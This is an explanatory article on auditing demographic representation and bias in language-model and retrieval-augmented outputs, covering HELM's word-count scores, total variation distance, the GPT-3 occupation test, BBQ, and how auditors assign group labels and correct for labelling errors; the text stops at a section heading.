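# Measuring demographic representation and bias in retrieved passages and language-model text

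## What does it mean for a model's output to represent a group fairly?

Demographic representation is how often a body of text mentions or shows members of different social groups, such as women and men, or people of different ethnic origins, religions or ages. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a lot of text about people, including biographies, reading lists and reference letters. Many of these systems search a collection of documents before writing, so auditors measure representation in both the retrieved passages and the text the model writes from them. They compare each group's share with a reference distribution, which might give every group an equal share or match the groups' shares of some population.

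Counting can establish that an answer names four men and one woman, but not whether that is fair. Calling it unfair requires a reason why the answer should have named more women.

### From a document collection to five names

A language model asked to "name five notable chemists" writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and picking one. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on a very large body of writing. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that many then train it further towards responses that people prefer. The picking usually involves chance, so the same request can bring up Marie Curie on one run and leave her out on the next. Because a single answer is weak evidence of whom the model tends to name, an auditor has to send the request many times, or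 send many requests like it, and look at the spread of answers.

Without a search, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search, and *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Before any requests come in, the operator cuts the documents into short passages. A separate model, the embedder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. When the chemists request comes in, the embedder converts it too, and the retriever fetches the passages with the nearest vectors. Some systems, including one studied in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026), then use a reranker to score the fetched passages again and keep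 the best few. The system adds the remaining passages to the request, and the language model writes an answer from the combined text, often citing a source beside each name.

An auditor can measure representation in the document collection, the retrieved passages, the written answer or the cited sources. The choice can change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 biographies of chemists, 150 of them about women. The retriever returns ten, and only the one on Marie Curie is about a woman. The answer names Curie, Antoine Lavoisier, Dmitri Mendeleev, Linus Pauling and Dorothy Hodgkin. It cites a biography for everyone except Hodgkin, whose name came from the model's training rather than the retrieved passages. Women then make up 15% of the collection, 10% of the retrieved passages, 40% of the people in the answer and 25% of the cited sources. All four figures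 are correct, but an audit that published only one of them would mislead readers.

An auditor also cannot conclude that a system is fair because its parts are. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that guaranteeing the fairness of each of two components does not guarantee the fairness of the system that joins them. Park and colleagues give the same warning about RAG, where a balanced set of passages need not lead to a balanced answer, and the answer is what the user receives. They also warn that averages can hide bias. If a system favours women on questions about human rights and men on questions about film, a score pooled over both topics can be close to neutral even though neither topic is balanced.

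Simply counting retrieved passages ignores their position in the ranking, which may matter, so auditors often use exposure, the attention they assume each passage receives. Counting citations does not establish which sources the model used, because it may cite a page that contributed nothing or take a fact from a page it never cites. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, therefore distinguish how many of a group's documents reach the model, how much they improve the answer, and how much the answer relies on them. Identifying the passages that an answer cites or relies on is called attribution.

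A test's design can rule out some of these complications. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) used a request very similar to the chemists one, for up to five role models in a given field, and measured gender in both the retrieved passages and the cited sources. The collection held 2,400 Wikipedia articles about women and 2,400 about men, so an overall shortage of women could not explain a skew in the passages or citations. The instructions also told the model to name only people in the supplied passages and to cite a title for each, conditions that ordinary users do not impose. If the model complies, these instructions rule out cases like Hodgkin's.

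### Appearance, description and treatment

People who call a model "biased" may be complaining about who appears in its text, how the text describes them, or how the system treats its users. These complaints require different measurements. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic representation separately from tests that change a group cue in the prompt and from tests of whether a model performs equally well for different groups.

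An answer might name three men and two women, as even a split as possible if all five people are men or women, but credit each man with a discovery and introduce each woman as the wife and assistant of a male colleague. That answer is fair in who appears but not in how it describes the women. Another answer might describe the work of five people accurately and respectfully but include only men.

Stereotypical association is hard to place in either category. It occurs when a text mentions some groups more often than others alongside a given word, such as "chemist". Auditors find it by counting who appears, but they usually look for it because they worry about what the text implies chemists are like.

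Treatment concerns the person asking. Some chatbots store the user's first name. Suppose Mary and John send the same request and get answers that list the same five chemists, all properly described, but John's answer explains the chemistry while Mary's gives only anecdotes. Neither answer looks wrong on its own, so auditors rely on the counterfactual test, in which they run one prompt repeatedly, change only the group cue (here the name) and compare the outputs. A system can do well on treatment and still do badly on appearance, for example if it gives Mary and John the same answer but all five chemists are men.

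Eloundou and colleagues use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user, as distinct from fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges. In their example, Mary and John give a model the same query, and it advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. If the model is run only once for each user, this difference could be due to chance, as could the reverse. Even a systematic difference is not always clearly unfair. Nobody can reliably infer a person's group from a name, which is a good reason to answer everyone alike, but tailoring an answer to a likely background might serve users better in some contexts. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge both arguments.

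Research on recommender systems, which Anthis and colleagues draw on, separates the consumers of content from its subjects and its producers. In the chemists case, the consumers are the users, the subjects are the chemists, and the producers are whoever wrote or published the biographies. A man may have written the passage on Curie, so an auditor who reports "the share of women among the cited sources" has to specify whether that means the people described or the authors.

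### Representational harm

Representational harm is the harm a system does to a social group by portraying it unfavourably, demeaning it, or failing to acknowledge that it exists. It is usually contrasted with allocational harm, in which people unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources because of the group they belong to. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits the distinction to earlier work by Barocas and others, and gives employment, finance and housing as typical settings for allocational harm. When a bank's model wrongly turns down a loan application, the applicant can identify the loan as what they lost. A chemist doesn't lose her job because a chatbot left her out of a list, but the concern is that such omissions affect what readers believe about women and chemistry, and therefore women's standing.

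Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define the idea more precisely by separating what a system does from its effect in the world. They distinguish three behaviours. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike in some trait that distinguishes them from outsiders, and treats that trait as a test of membership. A stereotype can be flattering, as in "women make patient, careful chemists". Demeaning sets a group apart as lower, without making the trait a test of membership. Erasure presents the social world as simpler than it is, for instance by denying that a group exists. On their account, such text does harm by entrenching a hierarchy in which some groups have more power and status than others.

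Erasure is the hardest of these to detect because it is often an omission. A list of five male chemists doesn't deny that women do chemistry, and someone who reads only that list could reasonably see no problem with it. If women are missing from hundreds of such lists, chance is a much less plausible explanation. This is probably the best argument for counting. But a count records only the system's behaviour, so it can't settle when entrenchment occurs. Corvi and colleagues hold that it occurs as soon as the system produces the text, while a sceptic might reply that an answer nobody reads entrenches nothing.

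Giving some users worse answers does not fit well under representational harm. Corvi and colleagues class it as a quality-of-service harm and place it closer to allocational harm, because the user immediately receives less of something. The nurse-and-doctor case is both a quality-of-service harm and a representational one, because the advice is unequal and repeats a stereotype. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often upstream of allocational ones. For example, if a school picks guest speakers from a chatbot's list of notable living chemists, the list affects who gets invited.

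### Who audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit roughly as a systematic evaluation of a system, usually against criteria set beforehand. For the chemists system, a criterion might be that women's share of the people named stays within some margin of a chosen reference share.

The developer that trained the language model can run such an audit. So can a deployer that builds a product on the model, such as a publisher that connects it to its own encyclopedia. Outsiders such as academics, journalists, non-profit groups and regulators also run audits. The labels for these roles are inconsistent. Cen and Alur call a consultant whom the company hires an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for those it has not hired. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call the same consultant a third party,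 and that the work may still not count as external oversight because the company is paying. It is more useful to ask who pays and who controls publication. Staff who audit their own organisation's product may have a conflict of interest in exposing its weaknesses, as *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) observes.

Insiders can examine more of a system than outsiders can. Eloundou and colleagues, writing from OpenAI, could take real ChatGPT conversations and generate new responses under different user names. No outsider could have done this with the same private data. But a developer may never see the documents that a deployer has connected to its model. The deployer can inspect the collection, the retrieved passages, the answers and the citations, but often knows little about the developer's training text.

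Most outsiders have what auditors call black-box access: they can send requests and read the responses. In the invented example, they could find the 40% and the 25% but not the 15% or the 10%. If the answer named five men, they could not tell whether the collection lacked women, the retriever had failed to return passages about them, or the model had not used those passages. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study a system's components separately. They want auditors to have white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internal workings, as well as information about its training data and development. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a minimum because it yields evidence about the actual system. Training data alone does not, since the same data can produce models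 that behave quite differently. The two positions are largely compatible for measuring representation, since black-box access can reveal a skew in the answers but is not enough to trace its origin.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers safety and security audits, reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that give outside assessors more access typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Bias auditors probably get no more access than safety and security auditors do.

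### Why measures built for decisions do not carry over

Much of the established work on algorithmic fairness concerns classifiers, systems that sort cases into categories. A lending model, for example, takes in an application and predicts whether the applicant will repay. The auditor knows each applicant's group and can check whether approval rates are equal across groups, a criterion known as demographic parity. With later records of who repaid, the auditor can also compare how often the model was wrong about each group. New York City's Local Law 144 takes a similar approach to hiring software. According to Cen and Alur, the law requires a yearly independent bias audit that reports selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

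The request for five chemists has none of these features. Nobody has applied for anything, and the system doesn't accept or reject anyone. There is also no correct list of five. Hundreds of chemists are notable, so leaving out Hodgkin is not an error in the way that refusing a loan to a reliable borrower is. A lending model takes people as input, often with their group on record, but the chemists appear in the output, so the auditor has to assign each one a group label afterward.

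The older measures still apply when someone uses a language model as a classifier, for example to screen job applications. *LangFair* (2025), which describes a software package for bias audits, recommends them for that use if the auditor can link each input to a group, and provides other measures for free text. Eloundou and colleagues also limit statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, to classification decisions. Anthis and colleagues think a general-purpose model serves so many populations and purposes that no developer could guarantee fairness across all of them, even on a single measure, so they recommend evaluating particular uses instead. They also doubt that equal rates would be enough, since hardly anyone considers demographic parity sufficient for fairness.

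Researchers can restore the missing decision by rewriting the question. Park and colleagues show the model two people, a man and a woman who are both correct answers, and let it choose either one, both, neither, or "insufficient information". They can then record the model's choice and compare it with the right answer, "both". This format is less realistic, because few people ask a chatbot questions that way. To measure the open answer itself, an auditor must compute a score from its words. The simplest such score counts words that mark a group, such as "she" and "he".

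## How does counting words produce a representation score?

Several audit tools take this kind of score from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of tests that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. The developers gave 30 language models the same tasks and scored the answers on accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness and bias. HELM judges fairness by whether a model is equally accurate for different groups, and bias by which words its answers contain, whether or not the answers are correct. Its two bias measures, demographic representation and stereotypical association, both start from lists of words.

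### From counts to a distance

For gender, HELM uses 20 female words, such as "she", "her", "mother" and "nieces", and 20 male words, such as "he", "his", "father" and "nephews". For race, it uses 20 surnames for White people, 20 for Asian people and 16 for Hispanic people, but has no list for Black people. Surnames are a poor guide to a person's race, and the calculation does not correct for this.

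A program counts every occurrence of each listed word in all the outputs a model produced for a task. It adds up the counts for each group, then divides each group's count by the total for all groups to get that group's share. It then measures how far these shares are from a reference distribution. HELM uses equal shares as the reference, which is a debatable choice, but the formula works with any other distribution.

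The measure of distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If there are *k* groups, and group *i* has an observed share *pᵢ* and a reference share *qᵢ*, then:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|p_i-q_i|$$

Suppose a model's outputs contain 300 female words and 700 male words. The shares are 0.3 and 0.7, and each differs from the reference share of 0.5 by 0.2. The differences add up to 0.4, and half of that, 0.2, is the score. The formula halves the sum because any excess in one group is matched by a shortfall elsewhere, so adding both counts the same imbalance twice. The score is therefore the fraction of the counted words that would have to switch groups to match the reference. In this example, switching 200 of the 1,000 words from male to female would leave 500 of each.

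The same calculation works for three groups. With counts of 800, 150 and 50, the shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reference share is one third for each group. The absolute differences are about 0.467, 0.183 and 0.283. They sum to about 0.933, and the score is half of that, about 0.47. Only the largest group exceeds its reference share, and about 467 of its words would have to be reassigned to the other two groups to make the shares equal.

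Total variation distance can reach 1 in general, but when the reference is equal shares among *k* groups, its maximum is (*k* − 1)/*k*. The score reaches this maximum when every counted word belongs to a single group. With two groups, half the words would have to move to make the shares equal, so the score is 0.5. With three groups, two thirds would have to move. The score can't be higher because at least one group always has its equal share or more, so at least 1/*k* of the words can stay where they are.

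Comparing a gender score with a race score is risky because their maximums differ. A score of 0.47 is 94% of the maximum for two groups but 70% of the maximum for three.

### Counting around a target word

A model could use as many female words as male words overall and still write about nurses as women and engineers as men. HELM's stereotypical association measure is meant to catch this. The program takes a target word, such as "nurse", sets aside every output that does not contain it, and computes the distance from equal shares in the outputs that remain. It repeats this for every target word on a list and averages the results:

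$$\text{stereotypical association}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{TVD}(p^{t},q)$$

Here *T* is the list of target words, |*T*| is the number of words in it, and *pᵗ* is the set of group shares in outputs containing the word *t*. HELM has one list of professions and another of adjectives.

Suppose a model writes only about nurses and engineers, and never about both in one text. Each profession's texts contain 1,000 gendered words, of which 90% are female in the nurse texts and 90% are male in the engineer texts.

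| Texts | Female words | Male words | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing "nurse" | 900 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Containing "engineer" | 100 | 900 | 0.4 |
| All texts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The demographic representation score is 0, the best possible, but the stereotypical association score is 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. An auditor who computed only the representation score would conclude that this model had no gender skew.

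The association measure counts a group word whenever it appears in the same output as the target word, even if it describes someone else. For example, "The nurse told him that his father was awake" adds three male words to the count for "nurse" but doesn't indicate the nurse's gender. This is likely to happen more often in longer outputs.

Averaging over target words also gives rare words as much influence as common ones. If "cinematographer" appears in a single output with a single gendered word, its score is 0.5, the maximum, whichever gender the word is. If a model has no gender skew, so that each gendered word is equally likely to be male or female, its expected score for a target word is 0.5 when the outputs contain one gendered word, 0.25 for two, about 0.19 for four and about 0.04 for a hundred. A long list of rarely used professions can therefore produce a high average by chance.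 HELM's list of professions also includes "ballerina", "businessman" and "housewife", which already imply a gender, so a model that uses them in their ordinary sense will score badly on them.

### What the arithmetic discards

Because the score divides by the total number of gendered words, it doesn't show how large that total was. One model might write 1,000 answers containing 700 male and 300 female words, and another might write 1,000 containing only seven male and three female words. Both score 0.2, although almost all of the second model's answers contain no gendered words.

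This happened in HELM's results on NarrativeQA, a task that asks questions about books and film scripts. All but three models scored 0.667 on racial representation, the maximum for three groups, which means that all the listed surnames a model used came from one group. But the models seldom used any listed surnames, and HELM's developers thought the effect was probably weak. A single "Johnson" in a model's entire output, with no other listed surname, is enough to produce the maximum. A model that never uses a listed word has no score, because its shares would be zero divided by zero, so whoever writes the program must decide what to report instead.

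The measure also counts words, not people or texts, so longer texts weigh more. Suppose that nine of ten biographies are short pieces about women with four female words each, and the tenth is a long piece about a man with 36 male words. Both totals are 36, so the score is 0, even though nine of the ten subjects are women. Pronouns make this worse because a writer may repeat "he" many times about one man. HELM illustrates its measure with three short sentences about mathematicians. Two refer to a man and contain three male words between them, and one refers to a woman and contains one female word. Counting words gives a score of 0.25, while counting sentences would give about 0.17.

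Writers may also mention gender only when it is unexpected, a problem that HELM acknowledges. If a text calls a man a "male nurse" but a woman just a "nurse", only the male count rises. The score could then suggest balance, or even a male skew, because the writer assumes that nurses are women.

Finally, the absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the skew. A text with 300 female and 700 male words scores 0.2, and so does one with 700 female and 300 male. *LLM Bias Evaluation (2024)*, which examined the gender of characters in stories by four models of that year, shows why this matters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made at most 5% of its nurses male and at least 95% of its firefighters male. It also made only 1% of its software engineers male, compared with 80% in US labour statistics. These figures count characters rather than words, but putting them into HELM's formula gives 0.49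 for software engineers and at least 0.45 for both nurses and firefighters. The formula treats all three as strong "stereotypical associations", although making 99% of software engineers female reverses the usual stereotype.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts for each group and the number of outputs that contained no listed words. Readers cannot recover these numbers from the score alone.

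### The GPT-3 occupation test

Two years before HELM, OpenAI tested how GPT-3 associated gender with occupation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (2020)*, which introduced the model, describes a method that, unlike HELM's, shows which gender each occupation leans towards. It uses the model's next-word probabilities rather than word counts in finished text. The researchers gave the model the opening "The {occupation} was a" for 388 occupations, and recorded an occupation as leaning male if male identifiers such as "man" were more probable as the next word than female ones such as "woman". They found that 83% of the occupations leaned male. When they changed the opening to "The competent {occupation} was a", most occupations leaned further towards men.

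The 83% is a share of occupations, so it can't be compared with HELM's scores. It also doesn't measure how strongly each occupation leans, since an occupation counts the same whether the male identifier is slightly more probable or a hundred times more probable. The neutral test can't separate associations with particular occupations from a general tendency to predict male words, because a model that favoured "man" over "woman" after any "was a" would lean male for nearly every occupation. The change with "competent" is harder to explain by such a tendency, because the ending of the prompt stayed the same.

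The researchers also computed an average bias score. For each occupation, they divided the probability of a female identifier by that of a male one and took the logarithm, then averaged the results. A negative score means a lean towards men, a positive score means a lean towards women, and zero means no lean on average. GPT-3's average was −1.11. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022)* reports the same kind of test on a larger model, whose average of −0.77 leans less towards men.

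When signed scores are averaged, opposite leans cancel. If "nurse" leaned female exactly as strongly as "engineer" leaned male, their average would be zero, the same misleading result that HELM's representation score gives for the texts in the table. HELM's association measure ignores direction, so opposite leans don't cancel. Reporting a signed score for each occupation preserves direction and avoids cancellation, but leaves the reader with 388 numbers.

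The GPT-3 test also requires access to the model's probabilities. In *HELM Lite*, which announced a smaller successor to HELM, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) noted that many newer models did not expose those probabilities to outside users. Word counting needs only the text, so an auditor can apply it to any model's answers and to the passages a retriever selects.

### What HELM found

HELM applied both bias measures to every main task in which models wrote free text. Bias scores were low on average and differed little between models. HELM also warned that even a low level of bias could do real harm and that more targeted tests were necessary.

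In those results, the models were mostly answering questions about supplied documents or summarising news articles. They were not asked to invent characters or list people in a profession. An accurate summary of an article about a men's football team will contain mostly male words, so HELM's formula scores it as biased. On the two news summarisation tasks, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, all the models had very similar association scores. HELM's developers suggested that a better measure would separate the skew in the source article from whatever the model adds. This seems right, and it applies equally to retrieval-augmented generation.

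Representation scores on those tasks varied more, but not consistently. YaLM, which has 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on data that included a lot of Russian text, had the highest racial score on both. On CNN/DailyMail it scored 0.651, close to the maximum of 0.667, and the next highest model scored 0.399. YaLM also had the worst gender score on CNN/DailyMail but was among the least gender-biased models on XSUM. Because both tasks involve summarising news in English, this difference makes it hard to treat a gender score from either one as a general property of the model.

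HELM's developers were also surprised to find that models that did well on its fairness measure tended to have more skewed gender representation, with an average correlation above 0.5 across tasks. They did not establish a cause, but a more capable model may reproduce its source more faithfully, including any imbalance between men and women in it. Bias also did not consistently rise with toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. T0++ was among the three least gender-biased models in head-to-head comparisons but the most toxic of all, while the original GPT-3 was among the four most gender-biased and one of the less toxic.

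*CLEVA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a later Chinese-language suite, adopted HELM's bias measures and compared 23 models, but its ranking is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but ranked near the bottom on gender bias, while most of the open-source models scored much better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the open-source models' shorter outputs, which they think carry less risk of bias.

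The formula does not obviously support that explanation, because it divides by the total number of listed words. Writing less therefore does not lower the score by itself, and the coin-toss example suggests that small counts raise it. Length could still affect the score in other ways. Short answers may contain no listed words, and a program that recorded those cases as zero would make terse models look unbiased. Longer answers may also describe people more, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Without the underlying counts, the ranking is weak evidence that GPT-4 was more biased than the others.

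### Whether current suites still report the measure

HELM's successors dropped the word-counting measure. When Liang and colleagues released HELM Lite in December 2023, they renamed the original suite "HELM Classic", limited the new one to capabilities such as mathematics and translation, and left safety for a separate benchmark. That benchmark, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), appeared in November 2024 and tested 24 models. It measured discrimination with BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups.

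BBQ scores a model's answers to multiple-choice questions instead of counting words in its writing. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is which of them probably planted the bomb. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct choice is "I don't know". Having a correct answer makes scoring much easier, but BBQ doesn't test open-ended writing. A model could answer every question correctly and still write mostly about men when someone asks for a story or a biography.

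BBQ may also be of little further use for testing new models. AIMS's *BBQ* page, on a Stanford site that collects models' benchmark responses, covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated, which generally means that leading models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. HELM will not supply replacements, because its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations and volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

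The word-count measures now appear mainly in surveys and software. Doan and colleagues' survey covers both. HELM's code is still available, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation still lists bias as something it can measure. The audit package LangFair computes stereotypical association for either professions or adjectives, using code adapted from HELM. The package FairLangProc offers both measures, but its function for demographic representation returns the count for each group instead of a distance. The auditor then has to choose a reference distribution and calculate the distance, but can see how many words the result is based on and which group has more of them.

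## How does an auditor decide which group a text is about?

Every count in a representation score depends on group labels, which are the auditor's decisions about which words, people or passages belong to which group. If an answer lists five chemists, the auditor cannot ask them how they identify, and a character in a story has no identity beyond what the text implies. Auditors therefore infer the group from names, pronouns, words on a predefined list, records about the person, or another model's classification.

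All five sources make mistakes. To find out how many, the auditor has people label a sample of texts by hand and compares their labels with the method's. Recall is the share of texts about women that the method labels "woman". Precision is the share of texts labelled "woman" that are about women. An auditor needs both figures, because a method that labelled every text "woman" would have perfect recall and poor precision. People also disagree with each other, so it helps to have several of them label the same texts.

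### Word lists

Word lists like HELM's are the simplest labelling method, and an auditor can run them on millions of answers with very little computation. HELM also published every word in its lists, so anyone can repeat the count or check the lists for faults.

The published female list contains "femen", apparently a mistake for "females", where the male list has "males", so a program that used the lists as printed would count "males" but not "females". Neither list includes "wife", "husband" or any first name, so the sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" contains no word from the female list.

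The surname lists also match words used as something other than surnames. "Hong" is on the Asian list, so an article about the Hong Kong stock market can raise the Asian count even if it mentions no people. "Medina", on the Hispanic list, is also a city in Saudi Arabia, and "Jackson", "Taylor" and "Scott", on the White list, are also common first names. An auditor who read a few hundred matches in context would soon notice these errors. Finding the people a list misses takes more work, because it means reading texts that contain no listed words.

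### Surnames as a proxy for race

An auditor can use census data to test how well the surnames on HELM's White, Hispanic and Asian lists predict race, because the census records both surname and race. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* covers all 162,253 surnames that occurred at least 100 times. An online table of those data, *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, gives the racial breakdown of each name.

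| Name on HELM's White list | Holders in 2010 | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 1,932,812 | 59.0% | 34.6% |
| Williams | 1,625,252 | 45.8% | 47.7% |
| Jackson | 708,099 | 39.9% | 53.0% |
| Martin | 702,625 | 74.8% | 15.8% |
| Harris | 624,252 | 51.4% | 42.4% |
| Robinson | 529,821 | 48.7% | 44.9% |
| All 20 names together | 15.7 million | 61% | 32% |

Nearly a third of the people with a surname on the "White" list were Black. Williams and Jackson each had more Black holders than White ones, and even Martin, which has the lowest Black share of the list's 20 names, was almost 16% Black. The Hispanic list is much more accurate, with 87% to 95% of the holders of each of its 16 names being Hispanic. Several names on the Asian list are as accurate or more so, including Chen (96% Asian) and Kim (94%), though Singh is lower at 83%.

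White and Black Americans share the surnames on the White list. If a model started writing more about Black characters called Williams and Jackson, HELM's measure would record more White people. Without a Black list, the measure cannot show whether a model leaves Black people out.

Adding a list of Black surnames would be of limited help. About 88% of people named Washington were Black, but roughly five times as many Black Americans were named Williams. In ordinary text, "Washington" is also likely to mean the city, the state or the first president.

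Counting surnames from lists gives skewed results if the lists cover different fractions of each group, even if every surname belongs to only one group. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), the ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans cover 14.2% of them, while the ten most common among White Americans cover only 4.4%. Suppose a text names 1,000 people from each group, with surnames as common as they are in the population. A program that looks for each group's top ten surnames would find about 142 Hispanic people and 44 White people. It would calculate a 76% Hispanic share, a distance of 0.26 from equal shares, although the text names equal numbers of both groups.

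An auditor can reduce the problem by using the full census table to split each person between groups, so that everyone with the surname Williams counts as 0.46 of a White person and 0.48 of a Black person. This gives sensible totals if the people in the text resemble the Americans who have those names, which may not be true of famous chemists or characters in a story set in Wales.

### First names and pronouns

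First names are a better guide to gender than surnames are to race. The U.S. Census Bureau found that, for most first names, at least 95% of the people who have the name are the same sex. A few common names, such as Harley, Emerson and Quinn, are close to evenly split, according to its *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Short lists are risky here too, because the ten most common male names cover 16% of men, while the ten most common female names cover just under 8% of women. A program with ten names for each would therefore find men about twice as often. American tables can also mislead about people from elsewhere. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy.

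Pronouns indicate gender more directly, but a program has to work out whom each one refers to, a task called coreference resolution. In "The farmer thanked the baker and lent her his coat", a word count finds one female and one male word, while a coreference program should link "her" to the baker and "his" to the farmer. The auditor can then count how many people of each gender the text mentions.

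Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, used the coreference program FastCoref to label animal characters and checked it against 200 stories they had labelled by hand. Overall accuracy was 95%. Precision was 1.00 for masculine characters but only 0.80 for feminine ones, so one in five of the "feminine" labels was wrong. Recall for feminine characters was 1.00, but the sample had only 50 stories per category, and finding no errors in 50 stories is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

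Coreference can't help when a text has no pronouns, as in a bare list of five chemists. Finkley and colleagues also point out that words such as "wife" and "brother" carry gender, but their pronoun method does not use them.

### Records about real people

When a text is about a real person, an auditor can often look up the person's group. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, has separate entries for properties such as gender, occupation and citizenship. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a search-system competition that took its labels from Wikidata. A program checked whether Wikidata listed an article's subject as human and, if so, read the "sex or gender" entry.

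That entry existed for 99.98% of the biographies. Other properties are less complete, and Wikidata lists a country of citizenship for only 74% of people. Ekstrand and colleagues could not easily tell whether the missing entries affect some regions more than others. If they do, dropping the people without an entry would skew the regional shares.

Metadata can cover almost everyone and still contain errors. However, English Wikipedia's policy favours a person's most recent reliably sourced statement of their own gender, and that policy probably influences Wikidata's editors. This links metadata to how people describe themselves, a link that surname lists lack.

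Ekstrand and colleagues compared one kind of label with human judgement. A program inferred the country of an article's sources from web addresses and publishers, and human assessors agreed with it on 82 of 90 web addresses (91%). Where several assessors had judged the same address, they agreed with one another on 26 of 32 (81%). The task was hard for people too, so disagreement with a human label did not always mean that the program was wrong.

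Metadata describes the subject of an article, not everyone in it. A passage from Marie Curie's biography gets the label "woman" even if it is mostly about her husband, Pierre. Invented characters usually have no useful record.

### Classifiers and model judges

An auditor can train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, or give written labelling instructions to a general-purpose language model, called a model judge. Either can combine clues that the other methods treat separately, such as names, titles and family relationships.

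The answer depends on how the instructions are worded. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether each text gave information about a female "anywhere", and then asked the same about a male. A biography of Marie Curie that mentions Pierre would get a yes to both questions, as would a biography of Pierre that mentions Marie.

A judge may also share the stereotypes the auditor is trying to measure. If it labels an unnamed nurse as a woman, it will inflate the count of female nurses and make the model under test look more stereotyped than it is. Testing the judge on texts that reverse the stereotype would show how often this happens.

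A judge's accuracy on one trait is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Kim and colleagues compared several judges with three human annotators on political leaning (left, centre or right), not gender. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the humans 60.0% of the time, close to the 64.0% agreement between the humans themselves. PoliticalBiasBERT, a classifier built for political bias, agreed with them 34.7% of the time, about what random guessing among three options would achieve. Gender is usually easier to identify from a text than political leaning, so the judge probably does better on it, but this needs a separate test.

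### What label errors do to a small share

A labelling method can be about 95% accurate and still badly misestimate a small group's share. Suppose a model's stories contain 1,000 characters, and 20 of them (2%) are women. The method correctly labels 18 of the women (90%) and mislabels 49 of the other 980 characters (5%) as women. It therefore labels 67 characters as women, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true share, and nearly three quarters of those labels are wrong.

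The same method would distort the results only slightly for a balanced set of stories. If 500 of the 1,000 characters were women, it would correctly identify 450 of them and mislabel 25 other characters as women, for a reported share of 47.5%. The method distorts small shares more because the other group has many more people to mislabel.

If the auditor knows the error rates, the distortion is reversible. Let π be the true share, *r* the reported share, *s* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of everyone else who wrongly get the label. Then:

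$$r=s\pi+f(1-\pi)\quad\text{so}\quad \pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know how often the method gives each label to texts about each group, and solves one equation per group.

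The correction assumes that the hand labels are right, that *s* is larger than *f*, and that both rates are the same in the audited texts as in the hand-labelled sample. The last assumption can easily fail, because a method tested on biographies may make different mistakes on stories, or on the output of a model that tends to produce unusual names.

The auditor also needs a precise estimate of *f*. If people check 200 characters who are not women and find ten mislabelled, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%. The formula gives a true share of 5.3% if *f* is 2%, and an impossible −1.6% if *f* is 8%. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point either way would take about 7,300 hand-labelled characters.

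Checking only the 67 characters labelled as women takes much less work. Removing the 49 mistakes leaves 18, or 1.8% of all characters, which is close to the true share. The auditor can then check a random sample of the characters not labelled as women to estimate how many women the method missed.

### People the labels leave out

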